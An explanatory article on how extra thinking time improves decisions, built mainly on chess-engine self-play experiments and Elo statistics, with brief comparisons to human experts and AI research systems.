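# How decision quality scales with thinking time in chess engines and human experts

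## What is measured when a player gets more time

Research on thinking time measures how much better a player, an expert or a program decides when given more time, with nothing else changed. Most of the exact measurements come from chess, where a tester can run the same program with a short and a long time limit and count the wins. Fewer studies cover human chess players, doctors and other professionals under time pressure, and AI systems that can use more or less computation before answering.

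Suppose an adviser starts thinking ten times faster, with the same knowledge, habits and blind spots. A client who used to wait ten days for a recommendation can now have it in one, or can still wait ten days and get what would have taken the adviser a hundred. Getting the advice sooner saves the client nine days. The value of the longer thinking is much less clear, because the adviser may find a flaw in the plan on what would have been day sixty, or may settle on an answer in the first week and spend the rest of the time confirming it.

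Laboratories that use AI systems for research face the same choice. Faster chips or more efficient software can make a model reason several times faster without adding to its knowledge, and the laboratory can then take the results sooner or let the model think longer before it commits to an experiment. A forecaster who expects a tenfold speedup to produce much better judgment will predict a different future from one who expects the same judgment in a tenth of the time. How much judgment improves with thinking time is an empirical question, and chess is a useful place to start because people have measured the effect well there.

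### Why chess, and how its clocks work

Chess is the standard test case because a clock records each player's thinking time, every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, and chess programs ("engines") now play so far above any human that they can evaluate each move. Published game records often include both clock times and engine evaluations. For example, *tournament chess games*, a collection from the free chess server Lichess, lists White's first move in the 2020 women's world championship match with 1 hour, 30 minutes and 43 seconds on the clock and an engine evaluation of a quarter of a pawn in White's favour. By July 2026, Lichess had also published engine evaluations of about 395 million separate positions.

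The time control sets how much thinking time each player gets. FIDE (2023), the International Chess Federation, defines blitz as more than 3 and at most 10 minutes per player, and rapid as more than 10 and less than 60. If players receive extra seconds with each move (an "increment"), FIDE includes sixty moves' worth in the total. For slower games, which players call classical, FIDE (2023) sets a minimum that rises with the players' ratings: 60 minutes each if both are rated below 1800, 90 if at least one is rated 1800 or higher, and 120 if at least one is rated 2400 or higher.

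Engine testers use much shorter games. A time limit written as "60+0.6" means 60 seconds for the game plus 0.6 seconds per move. Over sixty moves, that comes to 96 seconds, or 1.6 seconds a move, compared with about two minutes a move for a grandmaster in a classical game.

FIDE keeps separate rating lists for rapid and blitz, and it does not rate games in which the players have different amounts of time. So the official human ratings contain no equivalent of the cleanest engine experiment, in which one side gets twice as much time as the other. Researchers who study people mostly have to compare fast games with slow ones.

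### The Elo scale

Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised the rating scale that nearly all of this work uses. A win counts 1 point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. If *D* is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's average points per game should be

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For *D* = 100 the exponent is −0.25, 10^(−0.25) is 0.562, and 1 divided by 1.562 is 0.640.

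| Rating difference D | 10^(−D/400) | Expected score | Points per 100 games |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 0.750 | 0.571 | 57 |
| 100 | 0.562 | 0.640 | 64 |
| 200 | 0.316 | 0.760 | 76 |

FIDE itself takes scores from printed tables, which give .57, .64 and .76 for these three gaps. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* describes the formula as a close approximation to these tables.

The formula can also convert a match result into a rating gap. The developers of Stockfish, a free engine far stronger than any human, give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner was clearly stronger but scored only 58.5 points out of 100, which corresponds to a gap of about 60 Elo.

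Elo rating differences are meant to add up. If A is rated 100 points above B, and B 100 above C, then under the Elo formula A is 200 above C. So it makes sense to speak of a gain per doubling, which is the number of Elo points a player gains when its thinking time doubles and nothing else changes. Three doublings worth 50 points each should add up to 150 points.

The rating scale has no fixed zero, so adding 1,000 points to every player in the world would leave every prediction unchanged. FIDE calls its own scale "an arbitrary one". The landmarks come from habit. In *Time and Difficulty*, the computer scientist Regan (2024) puts a bright beginner at 1000, a good club player at 1600, a master at 2200 and a world champion at about 2800, with the engine Stockfish 16 at 3544. The older Stockfish 15.1, released in December 2022, was rated above 4000 on some other lists. Its rating was higher because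 those lists used different pools of opponents, not because the newer program was worse, and a rating has meaning only within its pool. Stockfish's developers consider it almost impossible to place their engine on the human scale, because a human would first have to take at least a handful of wins and draws from it.

The statistician Berg (2020), in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, tested the Elo formula on about 2.1 million games between humans rated 2000 or higher and nearly 100,000 games between engines rated above 2900. He found it largely accurate, except that it ignores the advantage of moving first, which is worth about 35 points to humans and 39 to engines. These figures give a sense of scale for any claimed gain from extra time. He also found a smaller error: human underdogs scored somewhat better than the formula predicts, and engine underdogs somewhat worse.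 A 50-point gain therefore doesn't mean quite the same thing for an engine as for a person, even before accounting for their separate rating pools.

### How an engine turns time into moves

An engine chooses a move by combining search with evaluation. Evaluation estimates how good a position is without looking further ahead, in pawns or hundredths of a pawn (centipawns). Stockfish's developers now set the unit so that an advantage of 1.00 means a 50% chance of winning against an equal opponent when each side has 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move.

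A chess engine searches by listing its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on, then evaluating the positions where the lines stop. It works backwards from these evaluations, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for itself. One move by one side is a ply, so finding a forced checkmate in five moves takes nine plies. Engines search to a depth of one ply, then two, then three, until the time for the move runs out, so more time lets them search deeper.

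Each round takes several times longer than the one before because the number of positions multiplies with every ply. With *b* moves available in each position, looking *d* plies ahead means visiting about *b*^*d* positions. At 30 moves per position, that is 900 positions after two plies, 27,000 after three and roughly 590 trillion after ten. According to *Playing Strength*, an entry on ChessProgramming.org, time is roughly proportional to positions visited, so the depth an engine reaches in time *T* grows like log *T* / log *b*. Doubling *T* adds log 2 / log *b* plies, whether the engine started with a second or an hour. For *b* = 30 this is about a fifth of a ply, so five doublings add about one ply.

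Real engines gain far more depth from extra time because they discard most branches after a shallow search. At high depths, Stockfish 15.1 considers the equivalent of about 1.5 moves per ply, so doubling its thinking time adds 1.7 plies. Because it discards branches this way, it sometimes misses a short checkmate that a plain search would have found.

The constant gain in depth per doubling is only a first approximation, though. In *Useful data*, the test results published by Stockfish's developers, Stockfish 17 (September 2024) visited 3,634 positions to reach depth 10 from the starting position, 631,058 to reach depth 20 and about 6.3 million to reach depth 30. Those counts imply 1.3 extra plies per doubling between depths 10 and 20, and 3 between depths 20 and 30. This is a single search from a single position, and the engine prunes more as it goes deeper, so it searches the later plies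 less thoroughly. A steady gain in depth also doesn't imply a steady gain in strength, since the Elo gain per doubling falls as the games get longer.

### Three yardsticks

The simplest way to measure the effect of time is to play two copies of one engine against each other with different clocks (a self-play match) and convert the score to Elo. The result depends on the starting positions. Stockfish's developers had version 17 play the 2021 version 14 at a time control of 60+0.6, using two sets of openings. Version 17 came out 164 Elo points ahead when the openings gave one side a clear advantage, but only 72 ahead when they were balanced. The engines and clocks were the same in both cases, but the balanced openings produced more draws. Draws also become more common as engines get stronger. Berg found that their share between equally rated engines rose from 46% to 84% with strength. A small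 Elo gain from extra time can therefore mean either that the time did little or that the weaker side was already good enough to draw.

Move quality can be measured without an opponent. A much stronger engine finds the best move in each position, and the analyst records how much worse the played move was. This suits human games well because it uses every move instead of one result per game. Regan combines a scaled version of the average loss with other measures of agreement with the engine to estimate an Elo rating from the moves alone, which he calls an intrinsic performance rating. For a 1979 tournament in Montreal, where Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal tied for first over 18 games each, he rates Karpov's play at 2625, give or take 155, and Tal's at 2730, give or take 185. These margins are far too wide to detect an effect of 50 points from one strong tournament.

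A deeper weakness is that the loss depends on the position as well as the player. Regan defines a position's hazard as the loss to expect from a player of a given rating,

expected loss = Σ pᵢ (u₁ − uᵢ)

where *u₁* is the value of the best move, *uᵢ* the value of move *i*, and *pᵢ* the probability that such a player chooses it. In a quiet position almost any sensible move costs nothing. In a sharp one a master may lose half a pawn on average. If fast and slow games lead to different kinds of position, a raw comparison of average losses mixes the effect of time with the effect of difficulty.

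A move's grade can also depend on how long the grading engine searches. In a sample position that Lichess prints with its data, a search to depth 31 ranked a pawn push first, at 1.90 pawns, just ahead of a bishop move at 1.86. A player who pushed the pawn would have received full marks from that search. At depth 34, the engine listed its two best moves, and the pawn push was not among them. At depth 36, it ranked the bishop move first and valued it at 3.11.

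Time odds measure the difference between two players as a ratio of thinking times rather than in Elo points. The tester gives the weaker side more time until the match comes out level, then reports the ratio. This avoids having to choose a definition of Elo, and a result such as "this engine needs six times as long to play as well as that one" is easy to understand. But the ratio holds only at the time control used in the test. Stockfish's developers put the odds between versions 14 and 17 at about 6 to 1 at 10+0.1, and at 16 to 1 at 60+0.6. The 16 to 1 figure also looks like an extrapolation, because the longest clock in the accompanying data gives version 14 eight times as long, and version 17 still wins.

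### More time, a better mind, more minds

All of these measures can detect an improvement without identifying its source. Giving the same player more time means increasing thinking time while knowledge and method stay fixed. For a program, doubling the processor's speed under the same time limit is equivalent to doubling the time. The relevant quantity in both cases is the speed of a single line of thought multiplied by the time it is allowed to run.

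Giving a player more time is different from improving the player's skill. Stockfish 17 beats Stockfish 14 with equal time because its evaluation and search rules are better, and a person who has studied for a year may beat their earlier self in the same way. Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases* explains that a given version plays better when it searches more positions per second, but that a difference in search speed between two versions doesn't indicate which is stronger.

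Adding processors or advisers lets several lines of thought run in parallel, but this can't always replace faster thinking. An adviser who thinks ten times faster could, in principle, do the work of ten ordinary advisers by taking their parts in turn, whereas the ten cannot always do the work of the fast one, because some steps depend on the result of the step before. Consistent with this, Stockfish's developers found in an older experiment at 60+0.6 that eight times as much time gained 218 Elo points, while eight parallel threads gained 179. The thread result overstates the benefit of parallel work in general, because the threads share a memory of what they have already searched and a committee does not.

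Outside engine matches, the three changes tend to come together. A new AI model may have better training, faster hardware and a larger thinking budget (the limit on time, tokens or computing cost for each problem), so a rise in its test score alone does not reveal how much each contributed. Learning makes the effect of extra time even harder to isolate. A chess engine that analyzes a move for an hour normally keeps the same evaluation and search rules throughout. A scientist who spends an extra month on a problem reads papers, runs trials and learns from both, so part of the apparent benefit of more time comes from becoming a better scientist.

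## Chess engines playing themselves with more time

Programmers have run self-play matches since the late 1970s, and the copy with more time to think has nearly always won. In the matches with enough games to show a trend, its margin shrinks as both copies get more time.

### Belle and the hundred-point rule

Ken Thompson ran the first of these tests with Belle, the computer world champion of the early 1980s, varying search depth rather than time. In 1982 he reported 100 games, 20 for each pair of neighbouring depths from 3 to 8 plies, in which an extra ply was worth 246 Elo on average. A year later he and Joe Condon reported 300 games in which every depth from 4 to 9 plies played every other, and the average fell to 217. Heinz (2000) collected these results and those of later tests in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*.

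If each ply takes about 5.5 times as long as the one before, adding a ply takes log₂ 5.5, or 2.46, doublings of time, so a gain of 246 points per ply equals 100 points per doubling. This agrees with a rule the computer scientist Monroe Newborn had suggested for doublings of speed. The 1983 average works out to 88 points per doubling, and Condon and Thompson remarked that ratings at the greater depths were growing more slowly than the rule predicted. In a 2005 interview, Thompson said the curve was bound to flatten, but that Belle had been on the steep part, where nobody could tell where the flattening would begin.

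A 20-game match is too short to measure precisely how much an extra ply of search helps. In one such match, the 5-ply Belle scored 14.5 points out of 20 against the 4-ply Belle, or 0.725. Heinz gives the standard error of a score *w* over *n* games as √(*w*(1−*w*)/*n*), which is 0.10 here, so the 95% range is 0.53 to 0.92. That range corresponds to an advantage of 20 to 426 Elo points for the extra ply.

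In later tests, the programs Hitech, Phoenix and The Turk gained between 195 and 228 rating points per extra ply, in matches of 16 to 80 games. Two experimenters varied time or speed directly. TechMate, running on a pair of Atari home computers, gained 156 points per doubling over 6,882 games, but few of those games were slow. Zugzwang, which was sped up by adding processors, gained 109 points per doubling over nine successive doublings, and the gain did not decline in matches of 50 games. Heinz reanalysed all of these experiments and concluded that none had enough games to show whether the gain was falling.

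### Enough games to see the gain fall

Heinz calculated that a match needs at least 1,000 games to show with 95% confidence that the gain from searching deeper is falling. He then played 17,150 games with Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of 1999. In the first 2,500, two identical copies played each other at 8 plies. White scored 51.4%, which was close enough to even for him to trust the opening book. In the other 14,650 games, one copy searched one ply deeper than the other, and the two swapped colours after each opening.

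| Depths (plies) | Games | Wins for deeper copy | Draws | Losses | Elo gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 v 5 | 3,000 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 v 6 | 3,000 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 v 7 | 3,000 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
| 9 v 8 | 2,500 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 |
| 10 v 9 | 1,050 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 |
| 11 v 10 | 1,050 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 |
| 12 v 11 | 1,050 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 |

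Heinz found with 95% confidence that an extra ply of search helped less between 9 and 12 plies than between 6 and 8, but he couldn't determine how fast the gain was shrinking. The data were also consistent with a constant gain up to 8 plies and a smaller constant gain after that, though he thought this very unlikely. As depth increased, the deeper-searching copy won fewer games and drew more, while its losses stayed at about 11%.

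In 2013 Diogo Ferreira ran a similar experiment with a stronger program, Houdini 1.5a, over 24,000 games. The gain per ply fell from about 142 rating points against a copy searching 6 plies to 66 against a copy searching 20. He also linked Houdini's ratings to the human scale by placing the 20-ply search on that scale, based on the quality of the players' moves at the 2013 Candidates Tournament.

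Elo gains per ply are hard to compare across programs and depths because the extra time each ply takes varies. In ProDeo, an engine by the Dutch programmer Ed Schröder, one more ply takes about one doubling of time, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Depth*. In Stockfish, the later plies each take much less than a doubling. *Experiments*, a web page of short articles on computer chess, reports a long series of matches for Stockfish 9 (2018) at different search depths. The ninth ply added 254 Elo, while plies 25 to 30 added about 28 each, or 167 in total. A search from the starting position to depth 30 visits only about ten times as many positions as a search to depth 24, which is 3.3 doublings. By this estimate, Stockfish 9 was still gaining about 50 Elo per doubling at those depths.

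### Doubling the clock

Later testers mostly varied the time or the number of positions searched. The fullest published series by time is *Doubling of time control*, which Andreas Strangmüller posted as fastgm in October 2016. In it, the engine Komodo 9.3 played itself on one processor core, with exactly twice as much time for one side as for the other. Each match had 3,000 games from 1,500 opening positions. The shortest time control was 10 seconds for the game plus 0.1 seconds per move, and the increment grew in proportion to the main time. Chess Programming Wiki's *Match Statistics* gives the full results.

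| Seconds for the game | Elo gain | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 v 10 | 144 | 44.97% | 49.20% | 5.83% |
| 40 v 20 | 133 | 41.27% | 54.00% | 4.73% |
| 80 v 40 | 112 | 36.67% | 57.93% | 5.40% |
| 160 v 80 | 101 | 32.67% | 63.03% | 4.30% |
| 320 v 160 | 93 | 30.47% | 65.33% | 4.20% |
| 640 v 320 | 73 | 25.17% | 70.47% | 4.37% |
| 1,280 v 640 | 59 | 21.77% | 73.17% | 5.07% |
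| 2,560 v 1,280 | 51 | 18.97% | 76.63% | 4.40% |

With 3,000 games a match, the margin of error is between 6 and 9 points either way, so the decline is real. The longest clock comes to 68 minutes by FIDE's sixty-move count, about the length of a slow human game. If every game lasted sixty moves and both sides used all their time, the last row would take 213 days of processor time, which is one reason long-clock tests are scarce.

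The eight gains in the table shrink as thinking time increases, but they add up to 766 points. The first reply in the forum thread misread the shrinking gains as the engine getting weaker, and took this as a flaw in the Elo system. Another poster, Sven Schüle, pointed out that only the differences shrink.

That total probably overstates what a direct match between the fastest and slowest Komodo would show. *Experiments* tested Stockfish 9 against a copy of itself, giving it two, four and eight times the copy's time, starting from 40 moves in 15 seconds. The first three doublings, measured separately, brought 109, 94 and 83 Elo, which add up to 286. The match with eight times the time gave 253. The data allow seven such comparisons. In six, the direct match gave between 3% and 12% less than the sum. In the slowest, which rests on matches of only 100 games, it gave slightly more (101 against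 97). Each shortfall is within the margin of error, and the comparisons share some of their games, but a shortfall in six out of seven suggests that adding up a long chain of doublings may overstate the total gain.

In slower games from the same Stockfish 9 series, the gain from doubling the thinking time fell to 66 Elo at 40 moves in 2 minutes, and was 46, 52 and 45 Elo at 5, 10 and 20 minutes. The tester took this as good news for faster hardware, with the end "nowhere in sight". But the last two matches had only 100 games each, and the true gain at 20 minutes could be anywhere from about 5 to 85 Elo.

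Measuring thinking time in positions searched instead of seconds removes the effect of differences between computers. Kai Laskos did this in 2013 with Houdini 3, across eleven doublings of that count. Hair used the same method with Gaviota, a weaker engine, in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* (about 2014).

| Positions per move, slower side | Houdini 3: gain from doubling | Gaviota: gain from doubling |
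|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,000 | 303 | 194 |
| 4,000 | 280 | 178 |
| 8,000 | 237 | 165 |
| 16,000 | 208 | 152 |
| 32,000 | 179 | 146 |
| 64,000 | 156 | 126 |
| 128,000 | 136 | 124 |
| 256,000 | 134 | – |
| 512,000 | 115 | – |
| 1,024,000 | 93 | – |
| 2,048,000 | 79 | – |

Houdini's eleven doublings added 1,920 Elo in total, roughly the gap between a beginner and a world champion on the human scale, if the two scales could be compared. Each early doubling added far more than Thompson's hundred points, and the last added less. At 2,000 positions per move, a doubling gained Houdini 50% more Elo than Gaviota, but by 128,000 positions the two engines' gains were nearly equal. A rule of thumb from one program at one speed therefore doesn't carry over to other programs or speeds.

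In 2021, a tester ran a series of matches with Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016, starting at 90 seconds a game and repeatedly halving the time. The first halving lowered its rating by only 14 Elo, but the losses grew much larger as the time got shorter. The gain per doubling fell below 70 points at around 1 million positions per move, whereas Houdini 3 reached that level at about 4 million. The first match had only 100 games. Even if four out of five were draws, the margin of error would be about 30 points either way, so the true difference could be zero or 40 points. The tester raised the number to 1,000 games only in the second half of the series, and the curve is still visibly uneven.

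### Do today's top engines gain anything?

Blass (March 2026) wrote in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, on the TalkChess forum, that engines used to gain about 70 Elo from a doubling of speed and that top engines now gain almost none, but he gave no data. Nobody appears to have published a match of Stockfish 17, 18 or 19 against itself with one side given twice the time, so the claim can only be checked against tests of slightly older versions.

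Stockfish's developers ran the most useful of these tests around 2022. They entered every version from 7 to 15 in one tournament twice, once with 5 seconds plus 0.05 seconds per move and once with 20% more time. In games from openings that favour one side, the extra time added 38 Elo to version 7 and 25 to version 15, with error margins of 4 to 7 points. Balanced openings gave nearly the same result. A 20% increase is about a quarter to a third of a doubling, so version 15 was still gaining roughly 75 to 95 Elo per doubling in these very fast games.

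The value of extra time stayed at about 40 points between Stockfish versions 7 and 11, even though the engine improved by 231 Elo. That value dropped around versions 12 and 13, just after the developers replaced Stockfish's hand-written evaluation with a neural network. The engine seems to have had less need to look further ahead because it could judge each position better. Higher strength alone doesn't explain the timing, since the four earlier improvements had left the value of extra time about the same.

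At slower speeds Blass is closer to the truth. The developers matched version 14 (2021) against version 17 (2024), keeping version 17 on a 60-second clock throughout. In one step they doubled version 14's time from 240 to 480 seconds a game, which improved its result by 42 Elo when the openings favoured one side and by only 12 when they were balanced. Each match had more than 70,000 games, so chance explains little of the difference. A current engine playing itself from balanced openings, on fast hardware and with hours on the clock, may well gain less than 12 Elo from a doubling. In fast games, or from lopsided openings, "almost 0" is wrong for every version anyone has tested.

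### How draws compress the scale

Version 14's gain shrank from 42 points to 12 because balanced openings lead to more draws. A player who never loses but draws 89% of games scores 55.5%, which the Elo formula converts to 38 points. Extra skill can raise that figure only by turning draws into wins. *Experiments* gives the same 89% draw rate for 402 games from the finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship, which uses powerful hardware and long time controls.

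More time produces more draws, even among engines of similar rating. In games from the CCRL rating list, engines rated around 3300 drew 65% of the time with 40 moves in 4 minutes, and 75% with ten times as long. H. G. Muller, a chess programmer, argued in *Elo points gain from doubling time* that this undermines the Elo scale. The Elo model assumes that results depend only on the difference between two ratings, and it loses its meaning if the same difference produces different results at different rating levels.

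One way round the problem is to drop the draws and compare wins with losses. The Elo formula then becomes

gain without draws = 400 · log₁₀(wins / losses)

In Komodo's first match, the ratio of wins to losses was 44.97% to 5.83%, or 7.71. Multiplying the base-10 logarithm of that ratio, 0.887, by 400 gives 355. In the last match, the ratio was 18.97% to 4.40%, or 4.31, which gives 254. On this measure, the gain from doubling the thinking time fell by 28%, while the ordinary Elo gain fell by 65%, from 144 to 51.

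The figures for the eight matches, in order, are 355, 376, 333, 352, 344, 304, 253 and 254. They are less precise than the Elo gains because they depend on a small number of losses (132 in the last match), and the margin of error is around 30 points either way. The first five show no clear trend. The figures decline only from the sixth doubling on, when the slower side already had more than five minutes for the game. Until then, the longer-thinking Komodo kept as large an advantage in decisive games as before, while such games became rarer.

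Gaviota's results are similar. Its ordinary gain per doubling fell from 194 to 124 Elo between 2,000 and 128,000 positions per move, a drop of 36%. Without draws, the gain fell from 265 to 245, a drop of 8%. Hair noted that Gaviota won about four games for each one it lost, and that Laskos had found a similar ratio for Houdini. Fritz 6 fits this pattern less well. Its gain without draws rose from 250 in the first match in Heinz's table to 301 in the second, but was down to 191 by the last.

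For Stockfish 14, the developers used a measure of this kind based on pairs of games, in which the two sides play the same opening once with each colour. It compares the number of pairs one side won with the number it lost and ignores tied pairs. Doubling the time from 240 to 480 seconds gained 48 points with lopsided openings and 53 with balanced ones. These aren't ordinary Elo points, but on this scale the apparent gap between 42 and 12 Elo disappears.

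Leaving out the draws, however, overstates how much the extra time achieved, because a draw from a lost position is a success for the weaker side. For someone who cares about results, 51 Elo is the right measure of Komodo's last doubling, since extra time gains nothing when the game is drawn either way. The ratio of wins to losses is the better guide to whether the copy with more time still finds moves that the other misses.

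### How often deeper search changes the move

Extra search can help only in positions where it leads the engine to a different move. Newborn suggested in 1985 that researchers could therefore, instead of playing games, have a program search a set of positions one ply deeper at a time and count how often its chosen move changed. He did this with Belle on 447 positions to 11 plies, and the rate at which its move changed closely tracked Thompson's match results.

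Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, had Phoenix and The Turk search about 1,000 positions to 9 plies, because self-play had failed to show diminishing returns. Deeper search had already brought shrinking gains in Othello and checkers, but in chess a program searching one ply deeper than its copy kept scoring up to 80%. They argued that chess programs made so many errors at these depths that the deeper copy always had plenty to exploit, and that long games gave the shallower copy more chances to go wrong. Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997), in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, also called the apparently steady gains in chess misleading. Heinz doubted that the evidence would pass a strict statistical test, but his own Fritz 6 matches later bore out the prediction that gains would shrink at greater depths.

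At first, counts of changed moves at those greater depths suggested the opposite. In 1997, Robert Hyatt and Newborn had the program Crafty search 347 positions to 14 plies, and at each ply from 9 onwards it still changed its choice 15% to 17% of the time. Heinz repeated the test with his own program, DarkThought, and found an average of about 16%. When he extended the search to 16 plies, the rate was still roughly 15%.

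With more time, an engine can keep changing its choice of move at a steady rate while its results in games improve by less and less. It may switch between two moves of nearly equal value, or return to a move it had preferred earlier. In *Experimental Results*, his account of the DarkThought test, Heinz says that almost all earlier researchers had counted only changes, without examining what kind of move was new. A count of changes also doesn't measure how much each one improved the position, and a player gains little by replacing a good move with one that is better by a hundredth of a pawn.

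The steady rate did not last. *The law of diminishing returns* (Schröder, 2002) reports counts recorded by Schröder's program Rebel, which found a new best move less than 2% of the time from 16 plies on. The choice of positions may explain part of the large gap between this figure and Heinz's 15%, since a program in ordinary use reaches 16 plies most easily when few pieces remain or one move is obvious. In 2005 Renze Steenhuisen ran Crafty to 20 plies on the positions from the earlier experiments, and to 18 plies on a set of 4,500 opening positions. The chance of a new best move fell exponentially with depth, and fell faster in positions nearer the end of the game.

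Guid and Bratko (2007) then tested what the rate of decline depends on by running Crafty, Rybka and Shredder on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. The rate varied with how far the position favoured one side, the quality of the program's evaluation and, to some extent, the phase of the game and the material on the board. So the value of further thought depends partly on the problem. The role of evaluation fits what happened to Stockfish after it adopted a neural network, although they tested much older programs.

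### The ceiling of perfect play

Chess has a best possible result from every position, and an engine that always achieves it can't improve. Checkers programs may have come close to that point earlier. The team behind the champion checkers program Chinook had reported shrinking gains from searching deeper, but Fierz (2003), in *In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checckers 1994*, calculated that their 40-game matches were too short to prove this. He repeated the experiment and also found shrinking gains, possibly because the programs were playing almost perfectly.

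In *Doubling of time control*, Laskos extrapolated Strangmüller's Komodo results to the point where doubling the thinking time brought no gain and every self-play game ended in a draw. He put that point at 3700 to 3800 on the CCRL scale, compared with about 3260 for Komodo at the longest time control. He thought that even at that level the engine would not be quite unbeatable from the normal starting position.

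Estimates of how much Komodo would gain from further doublings of thinking time depend heavily on which curve is extended. Its gain fell by about 13 points at each doubling. If that continued, the gain would reach zero after four more doublings, which would add only about 70 points in total. The same eight figures are also consistent with a gain that shrinks by about 14% at each doubling. That gain would never reach zero, and further doublings would add more than 300 points in total.

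Newer versions of Stockfish show that the engines of 2024 did not play perfectly. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, gained up to 46 Elo over version 17 and won four times as many game pairs as it lost. Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 more and won over three times as many pairs as it lost. A perfect player would never lose a game pair to its successor, so versions 17 and 18 must have made mistakes that lost them games. These results don't show whether more thinking time would have prevented those mistakes, because the newer versions also had new neural networks and training.

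### Gains against other opponents

Two copies of the same engine evaluate positions in the same way, so most of their differences in move choice arise because one has searched deeper, and the deeper search is usually right. Against a program with a different evaluation, some games depend on differences that neither program can resolve by searching. Testers therefore generally expect self-play to exaggerate the value of extra time. Heinz, reviewing the work up to 2000, called the size of this effect unresolved.

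Stockfish's own tests allow a rough estimate of how much self-play exaggerates the gain from extra time. In self-play at 10 seconds a game, a Stockfish from around 2020 gained 32 Elo from a 16% increase in speed. Scaled to a 20% time difference, that is 40 points if the faster side gets 20% more time, or 49 if the slower side gets 20% less. Version 11, from the same year, gained 41 to 43 points from a 20% advantage in the tournament described above, where most of its opponents were other versions. Self-play therefore seems to exaggerate the gain by between nothing and a fifth. However, the tournament games were half as long, which would have raised the gain a little, and every opponent was still a relative of Stockfish.

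Unrelated engines gain very different amounts from the same extra time. *Experiments* compares ratings from April 2018 on two CEGT lists, one played at 40 moves in 4 minutes and the other at 40 moves in 20 minutes. Every engine on the second list has five times as long, so a higher rating there shows only that an engine gained more from the extra time than its rivals did. Stockfish 9 rose by 5 points and Shredder 13 fell by 31. Alfil 15.4, rated nearly 900 points below Stockfish on the faster list, rose by 122.

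## More time compared with a better engine or more processors

More thinking time makes an engine stronger, but programmers can also improve how it evaluates positions, train it on more games or spread the search over more processors. Match results show roughly how much extra thinking time would give the same gain as each of these changes.

### A model of a fixed mind

Suppose a player estimates the value of a move and makes two kinds of error. One is a built-in misjudgment of size *b*, such as a habit of overrating knights, which stays the same however long the player thinks. The other is random, with a typical size of *s* after one minute. If every further minute is a fresh and independent look at the position, the random errors partly cancel, and after *t* minutes

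expected error = b² + s²/t

"Error" here means the squared difference between the estimate and the true value. With *b* at 10 centipawns and *s* at 40, the formula gives:

| Minutes | Built-in part | Random part | Expected error | Square root (centipawns) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100 | 1,600 | 1,700 | 41 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 500 | 22 |
| 16 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 14 |
| 64 | 100 | 25 | 125 | 11 |
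| 256 | 100 | 6 | 106 | 10 |

Doubling the thinking time from one minute to two removes 47% of the expected error, doubling it from 16 to 32 removes 25%, and doubling it from 64 to 128 removes 10%. More time stops helping much once *t* passes s²/b², which is 16 minutes here, because most of the remaining error doesn't depend on thinking time.

If the player's judgment improves so that *b* falls from 10 to 5, the expected error after one minute is 1,625, which the original player could match by thinking for three seconds longer. After 16 minutes it is 125, which the original player needs 64 minutes to reach. After 64 minutes it is 50, while the original player's error never falls below 100. Better judgment therefore saves almost no time when the player has only a minute to think, but with enough time it reduces the error to a level the original player could never reach. Working four times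 as fast is equivalent to having four times as long to think, whatever the time limit.

Real search departs from this model because looking ahead can also correct a faulty evaluation. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) gives the example of a neural network that prefers a move that wins a pawn until search finds the opponent's dangerous reply. Evaluation errors then matter only at the ends of the lines searched, and a line that ends in checkmate needs no evaluation. With unlimited time, an engine would play perfectly however bad its evaluation was. In practice, *b* shrinks as *t* grows, at least for mistakes that show up within the engine's horizon, so more time keeps helping beyond the point where the formula flattens.

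Very shallow search can fail to help. In *Efficient Thinking*, a self-published paper on a small chess network, Alsakka (2026) reports that looking one ply ahead lowered the network's rating from 1661 to 1627, because it made captures without seeing the recapture. The drop is well within his usual margin of error of about 100 points, but searching six plies ahead raised the rating by 447 points.

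### What a better Stockfish is worth in time

Stockfish's developers compared a better engine with more thinking time by playing version 14 (2021) against version 17 (2024) and giving version 14 more and more time. The table shows version 17's lead in Elo when it had 10 seconds per game plus 0.1 seconds per move, and when it had 60 seconds per game plus 0.6 seconds per move.

| Time for version 14 | 10 s, lopsided openings | 10 s, balanced | 60 s, lopsided | 60 s, balanced |
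|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal | 165 | 108 | 164 | 72 |
| 4 times | 42 | 11 | 88 | 19 |
| 6 times | 7 | −5 | 63 | 12 |
| 8 times | −18 | −15 | 46 | 7 |

In the 10-second games, the two versions were about level when version 14 had 6 times as long. The developers' factor of 16 for 60-second games lies beyond the last row, but it is a reasonable extrapolation. On their measure based on pairs of games, the last doubling of version 14's time cut version 17's lead by about 50 points and left it about 50 points ahead, with either set of openings. One more doubling, to 16 times, would bring the two level, though version 14 would need somewhat more time than that if the gains keep shrinking.

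The number of doublings the older engine needs is the newer engine's lead at equal time divided by the older engine's gain per doubling. On the pair-based measure, with lopsided openings, version 17 led by 185 points in the fast games and version 14 gained 67 per doubling. In the slower games the lead was 221 and the gain was 57. The factor widened because version 17 pulled further ahead and version 14 gained less from each doubling, and these two changes contributed about equally.

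Stockfish 17 needs about 10 seconds for a game to play as well as version 14 does in a one-minute game, so upgrading saves about 50 seconds. It can also match version 14's sixteen-minute game in one minute, which saves 15 minutes. In the release note for version 17, Stockfish's developers told users of version 14 that they could analyse games at least 6 times faster at roughly the same quality. Someone who keeps version 14 needs more time to get the same improvement, and the extra time increases with the quality they want.

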